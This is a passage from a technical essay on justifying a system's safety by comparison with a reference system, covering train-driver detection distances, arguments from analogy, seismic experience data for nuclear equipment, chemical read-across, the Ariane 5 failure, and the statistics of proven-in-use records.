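$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{(36.1\ \text{m/s})^2}{2 \times 1\ \text{m/s}^2} \approx 652\ \text{m}$$

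If the train starts braking closer than that, it reaches the car at a speed of $\sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$. The person in the car may still escape after hearing the horn, which Tagiew assumes is audible from 350 m. The following table applies these assumptions to four distances, with the horn and brakes starting at the same moment.

| Distance at which braking starts | Speed on reaching the car | Time between hearing the horn and impact |
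|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 124 km/h | 1.7 s |
| 300 m | 96 km/h | 9.6 s |
| 500 m | 63 km/h | 14 s |
| 652 m | train stops just short | no impact |

Tagiew concludes from this that it makes little sense to record an obstacle only as detected or missed. Detecting the car at 300 m doesn't prevent the collision, but it gives the person inside nearly ten seconds to get out. The useful measure is the distance by which the system has detected a given share of obstacles, such as half or 95% of them. Reaction time also has to be included, because a train at 130 km/h travels 36 m during each second of delay.

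A machine that braked at every shadow could detect real obstacles from far away, so its false alarms have to be measured too. An unnecessary emergency stop delays other trains and can damage the vehicle. Tagiew cites an earlier German proposal of at most one false emergency stop per 10,000 hours, and suggests allowing one false use of the horn per 100 hours. Increasing a detector's range usually produces more false alarms, so a fair comparison also requires knowing how often drivers brake or sound the horn unnecessarily.

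Comparing average distances can also be misleading. According to Tagiew, the distances at which drivers notice objects vary much more than those of computer vision systems. Suppose both have a median of 300 m, but the machine always detects the car between 280 m and 320 m, while drivers sometimes see it at 700 m and sometimes at 50 m. The drivers will occasionally stop in time, which the machine never will, but they will also sometimes give almost no warning. Which is safer depends on the whole distribution of distances and on how much each extra metre reduces the harm.

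### How far drivers can see

Tagiew collected the known measurements of the distances at which train drivers notice objects. In one set, the median distance for an object of 2 m² that contrasted well with its background was over 750 m by day but 180 m at night. With poor contrast, it was 500 m by day and under 60 m at night. In another source, the distances were 300 m for a car and 240 m for a person by day, and less than 60 m for either at night. A driver on a 130 km/h line could therefore stop short of a car only if it stood out clearly in daylight.

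The largest recent effort to measure drivers' performance was the German project ATO-Sense, which ran from January 2021 to October 2023. It included two simulator studies, one at the Technical University of Berlin and one at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, in which drivers had to spot objects on the track. DZSF's *Train Driver Performance Measurements in Simulator from ATO-Sense Project (ATOSenseData)* contains 424 decisions by 25 drivers from the DLR study and 287 decisions by 18 drivers from the Berlin study. *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (2025) covers 43 drivers, the same number as the two studies combined. They drove towards stationary objects of various sizes and contrasts, using two train protection systems.

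In *Train Driver Visual Performance*, Cogan and Milius (2024) analysed the reaction times of 18 active drivers in a simulator using survival analysis, a statistical method that models the time until an event occurs. Object size, contrast and train speed all had significant effects, and drivers reacted sooner to larger objects and higher contrast. In *When Something Is in the Way*, Wasle and colleagues varied the same factors with professional drivers in a simulator and added an online study of a larger group who weren't train drivers.

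These studies improve on having almost no data, but they don't yet establish a standard for approving a machine. The two ATO-Sense studies recorded about 17 decisions per driver, spread over many combinations of conditions. DLR's *ATO-Sense* describes how the project turned the results into a model meant to predict drivers' performance in different situations. A proposer would need to know how well that model works in conditions the simulators didn't cover. Tagiew's collection, for instance, has no separate figures for rain or fog.

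Simulators may also misrepresent ordinary driving. The drivers knew they had to look for objects, whereas a driver on a real line may go months without meeting one, so the results probably make drivers look more alert than they usually are. But distant objects may be harder to see on a simulator screen than through a windscreen, which would make drivers look worse. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Someone also has to decide whether the machine should match an average driver, a very good one, or the actual mix of drivers, including tired ones.

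A further difficulty is that a machine could match train drivers at night while detecting almost nothing, if drivers can hardly see a dark car before hitting it. Railways are acceptably safe at night largely because signalling keeps trains apart and obstacles are rare, so their safety record is little evidence of how well drivers see.

A machine with lidar might well do much better than drivers at night and somewhat worse by day. If the numbers from the tram example applied here, casualties would fall from 4 to 1 at night and rise from 6 to 8 by day, reducing the total from 10 to 9. Requiring the machine to match drivers separately by day and by night would prevent the daytime increase, but it would also mean rejecting or delaying a machine that saves lives overall.

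### Tasks that detection distance leaves out

Drivers do more than detect objects. *Beyond object identification*, a study of how drivers judge the risk of collision, assumes that they interpret what they see to anticipate what will happen next. A driver might treat a track worker who is watching the train differently from a child running towards the line, even if both are 240 m away. Tagiew adds that drivers notice buckled rails, damaged overhead wires and faulty crossing gates, and that they feel or hear a collision they failed to foresee. If nobody provides for these tasks, a train with excellent obstacle detection could still be less safe without its driver.

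Machine learning adds a difficulty because a learned component's training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet. Delseny and colleagues list the resulting error as inherent to the method. A detector that matches drivers on every tested obstacle may fail on an unusual one that any driver would recognise. The proposer therefore has to justify the choice of test obstacles as well as the scores.

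French guidance on driverless road vehicles is more cautious about using human drivers as the reference. In its 2025 guide, STRMTG expects a driverless system to be compared with another driverless system, but allows exceptions for shared components if the qualified body accepts them. Where there is neither a standard nor an acceptable reference, STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* sets out a detailed risk analysis instead. This approach removes the need to decide how good a human driver is, but the first driverless systems then cannot use comparison to avoid the detailed analysis. STRMTG also requires a separate safety analysis of every route.

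EPSF, France's rail safety authority, published its first thoughts on authorising machine learning for trains in *Intelligence artificielle* (2023). It acknowledged that it had no expertise in machine learning and was setting out its understanding at the time. A proposer who relied on a comparison with drivers would therefore have had to explain much of the technology to EPSF as well as make the safety case.

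The EU's AI Act, amended in 2026, leaves most of this to rail law. AI safety components in products covered by the EU directive on rail interoperability can count as high-risk, but most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to them directly. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules under that directive.

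## Which similarities between two systems matter

Counting similarities is a poor way to decide whether one system can stand in for another. The two level crossings in the earlier example had identical components, but the copy was more dangerous because its trains were faster. An engineer can compare how far away a train driver and a computer vision system each detect a stranded car, even though the two have almost nothing in common physically. Philosophers who study arguments from analogy have looked for a better method, and much of their work applies to safety.

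### What makes an argument from analogy work

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such an argument. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. In a safety comparison, the source is the reference system, the target is the system under assessment, and the further feature is acceptable safety. The conclusion can be false even if every premise is true, and nobody has found a general rule that separates good arguments of this form from bad ones.

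The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two things the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the assessed system that the new one may or may not share. It is the easiest of the three to overlook in safety work, because people seldom write down what they haven't checked.

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant made the conclusion of an analogy somewhat more probable. One of the encyclopedia's examples shows that an extra resemblance can instead weaken the argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, like Antarctica, but it was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is more likely to have had life than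 present-day Mars is, even though present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed three requirements in 1966 for an argument by analogy from one system (the source) to another (the target). The two must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally related to the feature that the argument transfers. The target must not be known to lack any of the source's essential properties or causal relations. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. In Hesse's view, that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

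The encyclopedia calls all three requirements too strict. Mathematicians draw analogies between objects that have no observable properties. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other ways, although he knew of no causal link between those similarities and the attraction. A difference can also be essential for one conclusion but irrelevant to another.

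Franklin's example is a weaker objection where safety is concerned. He ended his argument by calling for an experiment, and a strong correlation is often reason enough to try something. A firm that relies on a reference system wants to be excused from the experiment, so it seems fair to ask it for a causal explanation.

Paul Bartha's account, published in 2010, keeps Hesse's emphasis on what connects the features but is more flexible. It requires a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the feature to be transferred. This connection may be a cause, a mathematical proof or something else, depending on the subject. The account also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between source and target. Only differences that affect something the connection depends on are critical. In practice, this means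 explaining why the source has the feature, listing what that explanation relies on, and checking those items in the target.

A reference system needs a safety analysis as well as a good record. The record of a level crossing shows that it has been safe, but without an analysis of why, nobody can tell which differences between it and a new system are critical to safety.

A regulator also needs more than Bartha's conditions provide. Meeting them shows only that the connection *could* hold in the target, which is enough to make a conclusion worth investigating. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, which is structurally similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. The analogy was a good reason to test that guess, but not to accept it without testing.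 Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

### Judging likeness hazard by hazard

Suppose a waterworks has used a type of pump for ten years without trouble, and a chemical plant wants to use the same type to pump a solvent. The following invented table compares the two installations for three hazards.

| Hazard | What it depends on | Are the installations alike in this? |
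|---|---|---|
| The motor overheats | Load and room temperature | Yes |
| The seal leaks | Seal material and the liquid pumped | No, the liquid is different |
| The casing gives someone an electric shock | How the electrician earthed the pump | Nobody has checked |

The waterworks' record is good evidence about overheating but little evidence about leaks, because the solvent may attack a rubber seal that water never harmed. The earthing belongs to the neutral analogy, meaning it is not yet known whether the two systems are alike in this respect, and an electrician could find out with a quick test.

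The comparison has to follow each hazard through to the harm it could cause. A leak at the waterworks leaves a puddle, whereas a solvent leak can start a fire, so the risk would be higher even if the plant fitted a seal that leaked no more often than the old one. Under the four rail conditions, the change of liquid would count as a difference in operating conditions, but the engineers would still have to work out which hazards it affected.

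### Equipment that has survived earthquakes

The American nuclear industry has used this kind of reasoning on a large scale. In 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised a concern about older plants, whose equipment had never met the newer rules on withstanding earthquakes. Those rules call for tests or detailed analysis, and removing equipment from working plants to shake it was impractical. The plants' owners formed the Seismic Qualification Utility Group (SQUG) to look for other evidence. Conventional power stations and factories contain many of the same kinds of pumps, valves and electrical cabinets, and some of these facilities had been through severe earthquakes.

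SQUG and the NRC chose a panel of five experts in 1983 to judge whether this experience could replace a formal test. *Use of Seismic Experience and Test Data to Show Ruggedness of Equipment* (Kennedy, von Riesemann and colleagues, 1992) gives the panel's conclusions and reasoning.

SQUG's consultants mainly surveyed sites shaken by six earthquakes, from San Fernando in 1971 (magnitude 6.5) to Mexico in 1985 (magnitude 8.1). They also searched the literature on five other earthquakes for reports of failed equipment, which reduced the risk of counting only equipment that had survived. All the panel members walked through three of the Californian sites and spoke to operators who had been on duty during or soon after the San Fernando earthquake. Each member also visited at least five nuclear plants to judge whether the equipment there was similar to that in conventional plants. The panel concluded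 that it was similar and at least as rugged.

The panel grouped the equipment into classes such as transformers, battery chargers, horizontal pumps and air compressors. The reference here is a whole class of machines with a shared history, whereas a railway usually picks a single system. A class provides more evidence than one machine, but its members vary, so somebody has to decide which machines belong in it.

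#### Comparing the site with the evidence

The panel also had to decide how much shaking the evidence covered. Every cabinet has natural frequencies at which it sways most easily, and an earthquake shakes it at many frequencies at once. Engineers therefore describe the shaking with a response spectrum, which gives, for each frequency, the peak acceleration of a simple oscillator tuned to it.

The panel took sites where the peak ground acceleration had exceeded about 0.4 g (0.4 times the acceleration of gravity) and estimated the average motion there. It set its capacity curve, the Bounding Spectrum, at about two-thirds of that motion, which leaves a margin. Write $C(f)$ for this capacity at frequency $f$, $D(f)$ for the demand, meaning the shaking that the nuclear site has to be designed for, and $f_0$ for the equipment's lowest natural frequency. The basic test is

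$$D(f) \le C(f) \quad \text{for all } f \ge f_0$$

The following table sets some of the panel's values against those of an invented site.

| Frequency | Bounding Spectrum | Demand at the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 0.80 g | 0.90 g |
| 8 Hz | 0.75 g | 0.72 g |
| 10 Hz | 0.60 g | 0.55 g |
| 16 Hz | 0.45 g | 0.40 g |
| 20 Hz | 0.39 g | 0.36 g |
| Above 33 Hz | 0.33 g | 0.30 g |

A stiff cabinet near ground level passes even though the site exceeds the curve at 5 Hz, because the cabinet's lowest natural frequency is 10 Hz.

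A more flexible cabinet, with a lowest natural frequency of 5 Hz, needs a different test. Most of the power in a typical earthquake lies below about 7 Hz, where the building and the cabinet may resonate together. For equipment with a lowest natural frequency below about 8 Hz, the panel therefore compared the floor motion with 1.5 times the Bounding Spectrum, a limit of 1.2 g at 5 Hz. If the building amplified the ground motion from 0.9 g to 1.4 g over a broad range around that frequency, the cabinet would fail the test. Two cabinets of the same class in the same room can therefore get different results.

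A cabinet that fails this test wouldn't necessarily break, because the curve represents shaking that similar equipment is known to have survived, and that equipment might well survive more. Engineers call items that fail the test outliers and assess them separately. In *Seismic Capacity of SQUG Outliers Subject to High Frequency Accelerations*, Mackenzie, Wilson and Kourepinis consider outliers exposed to rapid shaking, where the curve is lowest.

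#### Rules about what belongs in a class

A cabinet that passes the test on shaking might still have a weakness that the surveyed ones lacked, so the panel attached conditions to each class and often gave a physical reason for them.

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The cabinet has strong, stiff anchorage. | A cabinet that can rock may move too far or resonate with the building. |
| Equipment fixed to the outside of the cabinet weighs less than about 100 pounds (45 kg). | Extra weight can raise the centre of gravity or twist the cabinet. |
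| Removable circuit breakers can't slide far sideways. | Sliding could disconnect their contacts. |
| A transformer's coils can't slide or rock much inside their cabinet. | Movement could damage the wiring or cause a short circuit. |
| The general layout resembles that in an American industry standard. | The surveys don't cover unusual designs. |

These conditions follow the route by which an earthquake does damage, from the floor through the bolts and the cabinet to the parts inside. The condition on transformer coils shows why somebody has to look at the actual equipment. The installation instructions for some transformers recommend removing the bolts that secure the coils during transport. An owner who followed those instructions could have a transformer of the right type that no longer met the condition.

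Anchorage gets the closest attention. Kennedy and colleagues warn that a bolt may pass through a layer of grout and barely enter the concrete beneath, making it virtually useless in an earthquake. It could still look sound from above. The panel wanted inspectors to look at the anchorage of every item and, in groups of a few hundred bolts, to check the tightness of at least a quarter.

#### What the surveys could not settle

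The most important gap concerns relays, the electrically operated switches that control much of a plant. Shaking can make their contacts open or close briefly (called chatter), which may trip a circuit breaker. The surveys show that relays nearly always work after an earthquake, but not that they stay in the right position during one.

The surveys contained no well-documented case of chatter in auxiliary relays causing trouble, although several types had chattered in fairly gentle tests. Chatter may have happened in the surveyed plants without doing harm, but the panel pointed out that a nuclear plant might have different circuits, in which the same chatter mattered. It therefore left chatter out of its general conclusion and required a separate evaluation of the relays needed to shut the reactor down. The same relay could count as similar when the hazard was permanent damage but as unproven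 when the hazard was a false signal.

The panel also warned against applying its conclusions to newer commercial equipment without a detailed review. Many recent low-voltage cabinets had frames held together by a few sheet-metal screws, while older ones were made of solid welded steel. Manufacturers made such changes mainly for economic reasons. A buyer comparing function, voltage and catalogue description would find the old and new cabinets closely matched, even though the new one was much less stiff. The surveyed equipment had also never been exposed to radiation, so its record does not show how radiation affects ageing parts.

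For new plants, the NRC's *Seismic and Dynamic Qualification of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment* (2016) allows an applicant to propose using experience data. The applicant must document that the equipment in the database kept working during and after a severe earthquake and the equivalent of five smaller ones, in combination with other relevant loads. This strictness seems reasonable, because the original method was partly a response to the difficulty of removing equipment from working plants. Before a plant is built, its owner can test its equipment or buy models that have already passed.

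### Filling a gap in the data on a chemical

Chemists face a similar problem. Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, companies must supply data on properties such as skin irritation and toxicity to fish, and collecting the data often requires animal tests. With read-across, a company uses test results for one substance, the source, to predict the same property of another, the target.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks these predictions, and its *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) describes how its experts do so. The two substances must have similar structures, for example because they share a group of atoms that governs how they react. The company must also provide a hypothesis that explains why this similarity allows the prediction, and must account for the differences in structure. This closely matches Bartha's two conditions.

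#### Two kinds of hypothesis

A company may argue that test results for substance A predict the toxicity of substance B because both break down in the body into the same compound, C. The argument holds if C alone causes the toxic effect, so the company has to show that nothing else contributes to it, including other breakdown products, impurities, and any A or B that remains intact.

The company may instead argue that the body is exposed to different compounds that have the same type of effect. It then has to explain the biological mechanisms that should make the effects similar.

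In 2025 the Nordic Council of Ministers worked through a case involving isobutylparaben, a preservative in the paraben family, for which data were missing on sperm quality in rats exposed around the time of birth. Earlier research on a related paraben had found that young rats were less able to break it down than their mothers, which suggests that more of the original substance remains in their bodies during development. The Council therefore judged the case as one of different compounds with the same type of effect. A company that relied only on a shared breakdown product would have overlooked the young animals' exposure to the original substance.

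The company's hypothesis can also be that the target is less harmful than the source, rather than equally harmful, perhaps because less of it enters the body. In this worst-case approach, the company uses the source's result as a cautious estimate for the target. This is the same reasoning as $R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}}$ in a safety comparison, and it can justify using a reference that differs a good deal from the target, as long as the difference is known not to increase the risk.

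A company can also group several similar substances into a category. If toxicity rises steadily with the length of a carbon chain, for example, the company might predict the toxicity of a six-atom chain from tests on chains of four and eight. The pattern across the category shows how much a difference between substances matters, which data on a single source substance can't show.

#### How ECHA assesses the argument

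ECHA's experts first check the substances' identity and the documentation. Impurities can strongly affect how hazardous a substance is, so two products with the same main ingredient may not be interchangeable. If the documentation isn't comprehensive, ECHA can reject the argument without a scientific assessment.

The expert then chooses one of six scenarios, depending on the kind of hypothesis, whether there is a category, and whether the strength of the effect varies within it. Each scenario has a list of assessment elements, the scientific points that the argument depends on. ECHA lists nine for the scenario in which a single source and a single target are different compounds with the same type of effect. For each element, the expert selects a predefined conclusion about how adequate and robust the evidence is, and must justify the choice. The overall verdict rests on the conclusions for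 all the elements, so it isn't a measure of how similar the molecules are.

The expert repeats the assessment for each property, which is the chemical counterpart of going hazard by hazard. Two substances may be similar enough to use data on one to predict whether the other irritates skin, but not whether it causes cancer, because irritation and cancer develop through different biological mechanisms.

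ECHA accepted only 49% of 304 read-across hypotheses in companies' testing proposals. It says that read-across and other substitutes for standard data typically fail because they lack a solid scientific justification or adequate documentation. For instance, study summaries may contain too little detail for anyone to assess the results independently.

One company appealed the rejection of its read-across to ECHA's Board of Appeal and lost. ECHA's *Board of Appeal's latest decision emphasises the importance of fully justifying read-across* explains that companies should show how and why the similar properties result from the similar structure, not only that both similarities exist. Franklin's argument about lightning would probably not have met this requirement.

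ECHA doesn't do extra research to complete a weak argument, so the burden of proof is on the company, and some of the rejected predictions may well have been correct. A wrong rejection leads to an unnecessary test, often on animals, while a wrong acceptance could leave people exposed to a substance that nobody has properly tested.

### How software that worked on Ariane 4 destroyed Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first launch, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an independent inquiry board, attributes the loss to software carried over from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

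The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5's unit was practically the same as Ariane 4's. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

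During those 40 seconds, the software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the value grew in proportion to the velocity, then, to use invented figures, a value that reached 10,000 on Ariane 4 would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5, and the conversion would have failed.

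The actual value did exceed the limit. The designers had programmed the software to shut down its computer after any such error, because they assumed that the hardware would have developed a random fault and that a backup could take over. But the backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then processed diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data. It swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke apart.

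The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error of this kind and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal velocity variable on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the value well within the limit. The software's safety therefore depended on the trajectory, so the new trajectory was a critical difference in Bartha's sense.

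The project knew that Ariane 5 would fly differently, but nobody connected this with the limits within which the unit would work. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the unit's documents did not state those limits. The justification for leaving the variables unprotected was in such a large body of documentation that an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

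A ground test with simulated signals from the planned trajectory would have revealed the problem. The project simulated many complete flights, but with a software model in place of the real unit, partly because it considered the unit already fully qualified. Lions and the other board members accepted the project's reasons as technically valid but still saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment for Ariane 5.

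Removing the unnecessary feature would have made Ariane 5 less like Ariane 4 and would have saved it. As with the cold on Mars, the extra similarity counted against the conclusion. A longer record on Ariane 4 would not have helped either. A worn bearing fails from time to time, so years of use help engineers estimate how often to expect a failure. This software would fail only when the value exceeded the limit, and then every time, but no Ariane 4 flight could push the value that high.

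### Conditions for a valid comparison

These cases suggest six conditions, which a firm should check for each hazard.

1. The firm can explain why the reference system is safe. The explanation has to trace how the hazard could lead to harm and identify what prevents it. For AI models this is often the hardest condition to meet, since nobody can yet trace most of their behaviour to particular features.

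2. The new system has the features that the explanation relies on. Someone has to check this on the system as installed, because a matching name, class or drawing won't reveal a missing bolt.

3. The new system will operate within the range of conditions covered by the evidence, preferably with a margin. The firm should define that range in the quantities that matter for the hazard, such as the frequency of shaking or the build-up of horizontal velocity.

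4. Every known difference is harmless or has evidence of its own. A difference on the safe side is acceptable, but the firm needs a reason to believe that it is on the safe side.

5. The firm treats anything it hasn't checked as a possible difference. If the old system's records couldn't have revealed a problem, as with relay chatter, their silence isn't evidence of safety.

6. People outside the project can examine the argument and disagree with it. The Ariane inquiry recommended including outsiders in reviews of specifications, code and justification documents. It also wanted reviewers to consider the substance of the arguments instead of just checking that somebody had carried out the verifications.

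## How much a good operating record proves

The European rail rule requires a reference system to be proven in use but doesn't specify how long the record has to be. Statistics can at least partly answer that, and the answer depends on how rare failures have to be.

### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a system's dangerous failures occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so a clean record becomes less likely as the rate goes up. To get an upper bound on the rate, choose a confidence level $C$ and find the rate at which a clean record would have had a probability of only $1-C$:

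$$e^{-\lambda T} = 1 - C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{T}$$

For 95% confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about $3/T$.

The interlocking in the first section had run for ten years, or 87,600 hours, without a dangerous failure, which gives a bound of 3/87,600 failures per hour, or one every 3.3 years. So the engineers can't quite rule out that they have been lucky with equipment that fails dangerously every three or four years on average. The two clean years that French guidance requires of a reference system give a bound of one failure every eight months.

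The 95% means that a system with a true rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound.

The following table applies the formula to the two design targets that European rail law sets for electronic systems.

| Target | Failure-free hours needed | In years of one unit's running | With 1,000 units |
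|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in ten million hours | 30 million | about 3,400 | 3.4 years |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion | about 342,000 | 342 years |

A large fleet can show that it meets the weaker target in a few years, but showing that it meets the stricter one would take more than three centuries. A single failure during operation raises the bound from $3/T$ to about $4.7/T$, so the fleet would need 47 million hours instead of 30 million to meet the weaker target.

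### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes constant conditions. A thousand units running for 3.4 years accumulate 3,400 years of operation, but that record covers only three or four winters.

Judging a system by its operating record also assumes that failures are independent. If all the units run the same software, an error in handling a certain date will affect every unit on the same day, and the record before that day will contain no sign of it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites research in which even small departures from independence had a large effect on the conclusions.

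The bound also depends on staff noticing every failure. If they notice only a fraction $q$, it becomes $3/(qT)$, so missing half the failures doubles it. The kind of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's plans. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that counting failures without recording their kind can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to be cautious.

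A clean record is also weaker evidence when a firm picks its reference system because of that record. Suppose the firm looks through twenty systems, each with a 5% chance of reaching this point without a failure. The chance that at least one has a clean record is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The firm should therefore choose the reference for its similarity to the new system and look at the record afterwards.

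### Why testing can't show very high reliability in software

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either right or wrong for a given input and internal state. But its inputs arrive unpredictably from its surroundings, so its errors appear at random times.

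Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a typical requirement for aircraft control, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. That is an average of one failure in ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy of the system would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could do better by repairing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which removing a few bugs had reduced one program's failure probability from 0.98 to less than 0.001 per input. Even if that trend had continued indefinitely, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

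Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test ten inputs a second, the expected test time is only 1.3 years. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so its testers can't save much time this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a "prior" (a description of what someone believes before seeing the evidence) and updates it. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system with $t_0$ failure-free hours will survive another $t$ hours is

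$$P(\text{survives } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure.

A strong prior belief in a system's reliability can reduce the operating time needed to demonstrate it, but that belief needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which testers have 1,000 hours to show that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. The testers essentially have to believe this before they start. A good development process only modestly supports such a belief. If a company's method has produced five sufficiently reliable products out of five, an observer who started with no opinion should give the sixth a 6/7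 chance of success, or 86%. A mathematical proof that the program is correct helps more, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

Very reliable software can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American telephone switches that reportedly kept to at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can know in advance that a product is this good, so they suggest designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on such a product. British nuclear guidelines at the time didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A demand is an occasion when a protection system has to act, for example by shutting down a reactor. By the formula above, about 30,000 representative tests without a failure are enough to show a failure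 rate of at most one in 10,000 demands with 95% confidence, which is feasible.

Another response is to require confidence in only a short period of operation at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new type of aircraft. The regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. This limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt, but it doesn't remove the need for prior evidence, because the early passengers fly before there is much of a record.

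### What standards accept as proven in use

IEC 61508 is an international standard used in many industries for electronic safety systems. It gives each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, which are in effect limits on how often the function may fail dangerously. To call a component proven in use, a firm must show that dangerous design faults in it are unlikely enough that every safety function using it can still meet its level.

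According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the standard accepts only a record from an identical system under identical conditions of use. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) says that the compiled software and the processor chip must also be the same, and that the record must be long, for example a year or more. Retraining a machine-learning component to improve it changes the software, so it would interrupt the record each time. Deployment records of AI models have the same weakness because developers update the models often.

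Numerical thresholds can look more demanding than they are. Schäbe and Braband (2015) report in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that the railway signalling standard EN 50129 at the time recommended a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment for the two highest integrity levels, along with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. A million failure-free hours give an upper bound of three failures per million hours, which is thirty times the weaker of the two rail targets in the table. The recommendation therefore makes sense only if the safety analysis supplies most of the evidence.

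Schäbe and Braband also explain that firms need proven-in-use arguments when they want to put an existing product into a different environment. A demand for identical conditions rules out that use. Salako and colleagues have some sympathy with the view that the demand is too harsh. After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of the behaviour that the assessor wants to predict. But small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the record is still relevant, though somewhat less so, and it is hard to work out how much less. The second edition of IEC 61508 is still in force, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

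### How much of the record passes to a replacement

A firm that uses a reference system wants to give the new system some credit for the old one's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues worked out how much credit is justified when the new system does the same job in the same place and its makers think it is better (*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, 2020).

Write $p_A$ for the old system's probability of failing on a demand and $p_B$ for the new system's. Neither is known exactly. The central quantity in the model is the assessor's confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse:

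$$P(p_B \le p_A) = c$$

For a full Bayesian calculation, the assessor would have to state how probable every combination of $p_A$ and $p_B$ is, which nobody can do convincingly. Littlewood and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst answer compatible with them.

Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. These beliefs leave up to 11% of doubt. In the worst case, all of that doubt belongs to a new system that fails every time, so the average failure probability is

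$$0.11 \times 1 + 0.89 \times 0.001 \approx 0.11$$

An excellent old system and a fairly confident assessor therefore justify very little on their own. Tests of the new system change this quickly, because a system that always fails can't pass even one test. The last column of the table adds the belief that there is a 50% chance the old system has no faults.

| Tests of the new system, all passed | Worst-case average failure probability | The same, if the old system may be fault-free |
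|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

In the middle column, no number of tests can bring the result below 0.001. The assessor has said only that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is no worse, so both may fail exactly that often. This limit disappears if the assessor has reason to think that the old system may be perfect. It is therefore useful to investigate how good the old system is, not just whether it is good enough.

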